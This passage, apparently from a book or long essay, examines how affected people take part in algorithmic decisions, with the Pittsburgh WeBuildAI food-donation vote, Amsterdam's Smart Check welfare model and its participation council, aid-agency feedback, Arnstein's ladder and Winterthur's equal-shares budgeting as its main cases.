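Each participant saw two invented recipients at a time and chose which should get the food. The recipients differed in eight ways, including driving time, local poverty and how long they had gone without a donation. After 40 to 50 choices, software calculated how much weight the participant seemed to give each factor. As in a poverty formula, a recipient's score is the sum of the weighted factors. The method assumes that people waver, so a recipient with a slightly higher score is only slightly more likely to be chosen. Participants could also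 write their own points table. Fifteen people completed all the sessions, and ten preferred the model calculated from their choices. One man kept his own table even though the model predicted his answers better than the table did (90% against 76%), because he thought a policy should come from principles.

The answers depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote rules, but favoured short drives when she compared recipients, because the comparisons reminded her of daily work. She chose the model based on her comparisons as more practical, though it isn't obvious that either model reflects her real view.

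The researchers combined the models using a Borda count. With three options, each voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Suppose a dispatcher, a volunteer and a pantry manager are choosing among three other organisations. The volunteer's model subtracts half a point for every ten minutes of driving and adds one point for every ten percentage points of poverty. It gives the shelter in the table −1.5 + 4 = 2.5, the after-school club 1 and the church pantry 0.5. The pantry manager's model produces the same order. The dispatcher cares mostly about driving time and ranks them in reverse.

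| | Church pantry | After-school club | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Local poverty rate | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Dispatcher's points | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Volunteer's points | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pantry manager's points | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total with equal votes** | **2** | **3** | **4** |
| **Total with votes weighted 46, 19 and 24** | **92** | **89** | **86** |

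The shelter wins if the votes are equal. The last row uses the weights the Pittsburgh participants gave to staff, volunteers and recipient organisations, which reverse the order. Donors got the remaining 11%. Nearly all participants wanted staff to have the most influence, because staff knew the whole operation. Since each group divided its votes equally among its members, one employee's model counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation's.

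The researchers tested the result on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. The figures in *WeBuildAI* show an improvement on both fairness and distance:

| | Dispatchers | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
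| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

This was a simulation, so a pantry with a full fridge could not turn a delivery away. It also compared the vote with busy dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a sensible rule written by an expert alone. The gains may therefore come more from having a computer check every recipient than from having people vote.

A later system suggests that experts can get similar gains by themselves. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes software the researchers built for an Indiana programme that finds food banks for rejected truckloads. Psomas had also worked on the Pittsburgh project. The software chooses between the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, picking whichever has received less food per person it serves. In simulations for Indiana, this shared food almost equally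 and made drivers' routes on average only 12% longer than the best available ones. But the researchers defined fairness as equal food for every person who struggles to afford it, and a shelter manager might have wanted to give more to people with no kitchen.

The better argument for the Pittsburgh vote is that it settled a disagreement about values among the people who had to live with the result. It also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. Several didn't, and one employee realised she had mainly been hearing from those who complained.

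### The people who eat the food

Nobody took part as a person who eats the donated food. Staff of the recipient organisations, including someone from an animal shelter, spoke for these people instead. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food generally don't know how it reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. The researchers planned to include them in a later version.

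Practical obstacles don't fully excuse this. A researcher could have approached people in a pantry queue with a leaflet and an offer of pay. People who eat the food know whether bread arrives too stale to eat or the pantry closes before they finish work, even if they know little about dispatching. Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) includes clients who give feedback, help to run programmes or make decisions about them. For its research, the Colorado charity also spoke to people who had trouble getting food but received none directly from the charity.

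The Pittsburgh charity later adopted a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes "Suggested Nonprofits", which grew out of research with Lee and another researcher and became widely available in 2024. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. Dispatchers still make the final choice, and the charity's description doesn't mention a vote.

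The tool also leaves out data on how many people in an area lack food, because such figures don't exist for every place the charity's partners work. All the participants in the vote had wanted to favour poorer areas. The two factors that now move an organisation up the list, distance and time since the last donation, are the ones staff had weighted most heavily. The missing data may well be the reason, but participants who spent hours arguing for poorer neighbourhoods might still feel that they had lost. Food Rescue Hero reports that organisations which used to get little food now get more, but it gives no figures.

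*Current Projects*, a list from Lee's research group at UT Austin, says the group is still looking for ways to use the voting method on a larger scale.

### Amsterdam asks, then goes ahead

Amsterdam's Participation Council was an official body that represented welfare recipients. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates, and could advise the city even when not asked. In late 2021 officials presented Smart Check, a model for choosing which new welfare applications to investigate.

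In Amsterdam, an investigator can demand a welfare applicant's bank statements or turn up at their home, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that a model trained on about 3,400 past cases would pick fewer people to investigate and more of the right ones, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

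In March 2022, after three meetings, the council told the city to stop. According to an account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council said that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and that searching so much personal data was disproportionate when, by its own figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control.

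Officials removed age and reduced the number of variables, but continued the project. In May 2022 they found that the model was biased against migrants, much as the council had feared. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with other news organisations, found that it wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. By another measure it was harsher on Dutch people, because 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing that needed investigating, compared with 33.3% of the others. Officials chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged in each group, which spreads wrongful investigations evenly. That is a reasonable choice, but nobody can make it from statistics alone, because it depends on which unfairness matters more.

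The engineers then gave some past cases more weight and others less, until the gap between the groups had nearly disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the new version on almost 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam says the model seemed to do better than the old method and to flag fewer people wrongly. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations but wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

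Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had recommended ending it. The elected city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

The Participation Council changed the model's inputs and put its objections on record long before politicians reached a similar conclusion. But it couldn't stop the trial or make officials wait for the bias tests, which came two months after its letter. It also couldn't shift the discussion to what Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, and other advocates saw as the real problems: benefits that lagged behind prices, endless paperwork and officials' distrust. Smart Check looked for inclusion errors, and De Zwart asked why the city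 didn't build an algorithm for exclusion errors, to find people who were entitled to benefits but had never applied.

A veto in March 2022 would have spared applicants the pilot, but it would not have fixed the system the model was meant to replace. While developing the model, the city discovered that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people, and it has since gone back to relying on those caseworkers. Van der Vliet said the Participation Council had always considered the old system discriminatory. The council ceased to exist in 2024, so it can no longer press for that system to be fixed.

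### What aid agencies promise

People who receive emergency aid seldom have even an advisory council. The Core Humanitarian Standard, which aid organisations published in 2014 and revised in 2024, makes nine commitments to people in crises, including that they can take part in decisions that affect them and that they can complain safely and get a response.

Many agencies run complaint lines, help desks and suggestion boxes. These work best for specific problems, such as a missing ration or a guard who demands a bribe. Helpline staff can replace a lost food card, but they usually can't help a caller who says her camp needed firewood more than flour. Callers also need a phone and some confidence that they won't lose their aid for complaining.

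Surveys can reach people who never call. Ground Truth Solutions, a research organisation based in Vienna, asks people in crises whether aid meets their most important needs and whether they think agencies consider their views. Agencies can see whether opinion is improving or worsening. But the people surveyed don't write the questions, and a survey that samples only aid recipients misses everyone the agency turned away. Some people may say they are satisfied because they expect little, as the widows of Singur did about their health.

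Feeling heard is also different from having influence. In Pittsburgh, taking part made people trust the charity more before it had used their rule to send out any food. One volunteer's trust fell when she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty, although she still thought the algorithm was fair. A survey that measured only whether people feel heard would count her reaction as a failure, even though her trust fell because she understood the result.

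Language models can help staff read more of what people say. At 412 Food Rescue, one now sorts volunteers' comments and suggests which donors and recipients to follow up with. In a test, it found 96% of the problems volunteers had reported, and 71% of the problems it flagged were real. It also showed that 0.5% of donors accounted for more than 30% of the problems, so staff know whom to call first.

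An aid agency could sort calls and survey answers the same way, but it would need to check each language and group separately. If one minority makes 4% of all complaints, a model could miss every one and still find 96% overall. The Pittsburgh tool also covers only volunteers' feedback, so the people who eat the food are no better represented than they were in the vote.

### From being told to being able to refuse

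In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein argued that taking part without a shift in power was "an empty and frustrating process" for the powerless. She counted as tokenism informing people, consulting them, and seating them on committees that may advise while officials keep the right to decide. The Amsterdam council closely fits her description of such committees. A simplified version of her ladder, with a veto added, shows what each form of power would need to work.

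| Form of power | Time and pay | Information | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Little time, no cost to the person | A plain account of the rule and their own file | A right to receive both |
| Being consulted | A few hours, with pay and travel costs | What the answers could change | A published account of what the agency did with them |
| Advising | Regular paid meetings | Drafts, test results and an independent expert | A written reply before the system starts |
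| Sharing the decision | Months of paid work | Everything the staff have | A fixed number of votes, agreed in advance |
| Veto | The same, plus legal advice | The same, plus the effects of keeping the old system | A legal power with clear limits |

Even the first row requires a lot of an agency. Kersing's (2026) Rotterdam dissertation includes a speech by Ceylan, a critic of Dutch welfare, who wants people to see every file, notification and note that the municipality holds on them. People need to see the notes to know what to object to.

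The cases in earlier sections belong on different rows. Maryland consulted residents about ventilators. The Los Angeles advisory board shared decisions about the questions. Indonesian villagers ranked the households themselves, though the government had already fixed the number of payments. A higher row isn't better for everyone, because many people would rather get an accurate decision without spending an evening taking part. But an agency that only asks for advice shouldn't claim to share power.

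Paying people helps them take part, but the Pittsburgh researchers offered $10 an hour and eight of the 23 participants still dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed. A mother with two jobs may need child care and an evening meeting more than a larger fee. The meeting place can also affect how openly people speak. In the nine-country project that Ahrweiler led, monks and nuns ran "Safe Spaces" where vulnerable people could help design technology for welfare services. Someone who depends on a benefit may speak more freely there than in front of the officials who pay it.

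### Participation as decoration

Critics suspect that agencies use participation to make a settled plan look democratic, and the Amsterdam pilot offers some evidence for this. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the whole council was never going to back the idea because there was "too much emotion" in the group. If officials expected a refusal and meant to carry on anyway, only the details were open to advice, and they should have said so at the first meeting. But removing age was a real change, which a process meant only for show wouldn't have produced.

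An agency can make the suspicion easier to test by publishing, before the first meeting, which parts of the plan people may change and whether they may recommend dropping it. Afterwards it can list what they asked for, what it did, and why it refused the rest. A limited veto would go further. If the Participation Council had been able to delay Smart Check until independent tests were finished, the bias against migrants would have come out while the council's objection could still affect the decision.

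Another criticism is that participants don't represent anyone. Fifteen council members can't know the circumstances of about 35,000 welfare recipients, and experienced advocates may have different priorities from a young man applying for the first time. In Pittsburgh, participants answered an email from the charity, so people with no connection to it never heard of the study. Choosing people by lot, paying them and reserving places for applicants whom the agency refused would help. A small group still wouldn't be an exact sample of everyone affected, but officials who decide alone don't represent applicants either.

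### When the majority wants something else

Even in a representative group, the majority can outvote small minorities, and averaging people's answers can hide how much they disagree. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes an earlier project that combined 289 people's widely varying answers into one set of scores for ranking kidney patients. The Borda count uses each person's full ranking, which favors compromise options, but it doesn't guarantee that a minority will ever get the outcome it prefers, even over a long series of decisions.

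The Swiss city of Winterthur uses a method that gives minorities more. A foundation there invites about 40 residents, chosen by lot, to share out money for cultural projects each year. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, report that in 2025, 38 residents considered 121 proposals and gave 378,901 francs to 43 of them. Their software is based on the Method of Equal Shares, which divides the budget *B* equally among *n* voters, so that each has *B*/*n* to spend. Nobody handles actual money. A project of cost *c* goes ahead only if its supporters can pay for it together, at some price *q* for each unit of value *u* they see in it:

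*c* = sum over all voters of the smaller of *q* × *u* and the voter's remaining money

The software funds the project with the lowest *q*, takes the cost from its supporters' budgets and repeats this until no group can afford another project.

The refugee camp from the discussion of community needs shows the difference. Of its 1,000 residents, 900 want firewood and 100 need latrines they can reach. Suppose the camp has $10,000 and can choose from four firewood projects at $2,500 each and the latrines at $1,000. If the most popular projects are funded first until the money runs out, all of it goes to firewood. With equal shares, each resident has $10 to spend, so the 100 can pay for the latrines and the 900 can pay for three firewood projects. That leaves $1,500, too little for the fourth, and a committee would need a rule for spending it.

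Winterthur added a second stage to this. Residents agreed on eight goals, such as inclusion or support for newcomers, and small groups judged how well each proposal served them. Both the groups' judgements and residents' individual votes carried spending power. Each winning project got a "voting receipt" that showed how much of its cost came from individuals and how much from the groups, which is a clearer explanation than refused applicants for home care in Australia get.

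The residents of Winterthur were choosing concerts and exhibitions, so losing the vote didn't leave anyone hungry. Equal shares protects a minority in proportion to its size, which can differ a lot from the harm it faces. If the latrines cost $1,500 instead of $1,000, the 100 disabled residents are $500 short, even though the other 900 have $1,500 left over. They would need some of their neighbours to vote for the latrines too, or a right to a usable latrine that doesn't depend on the vote.
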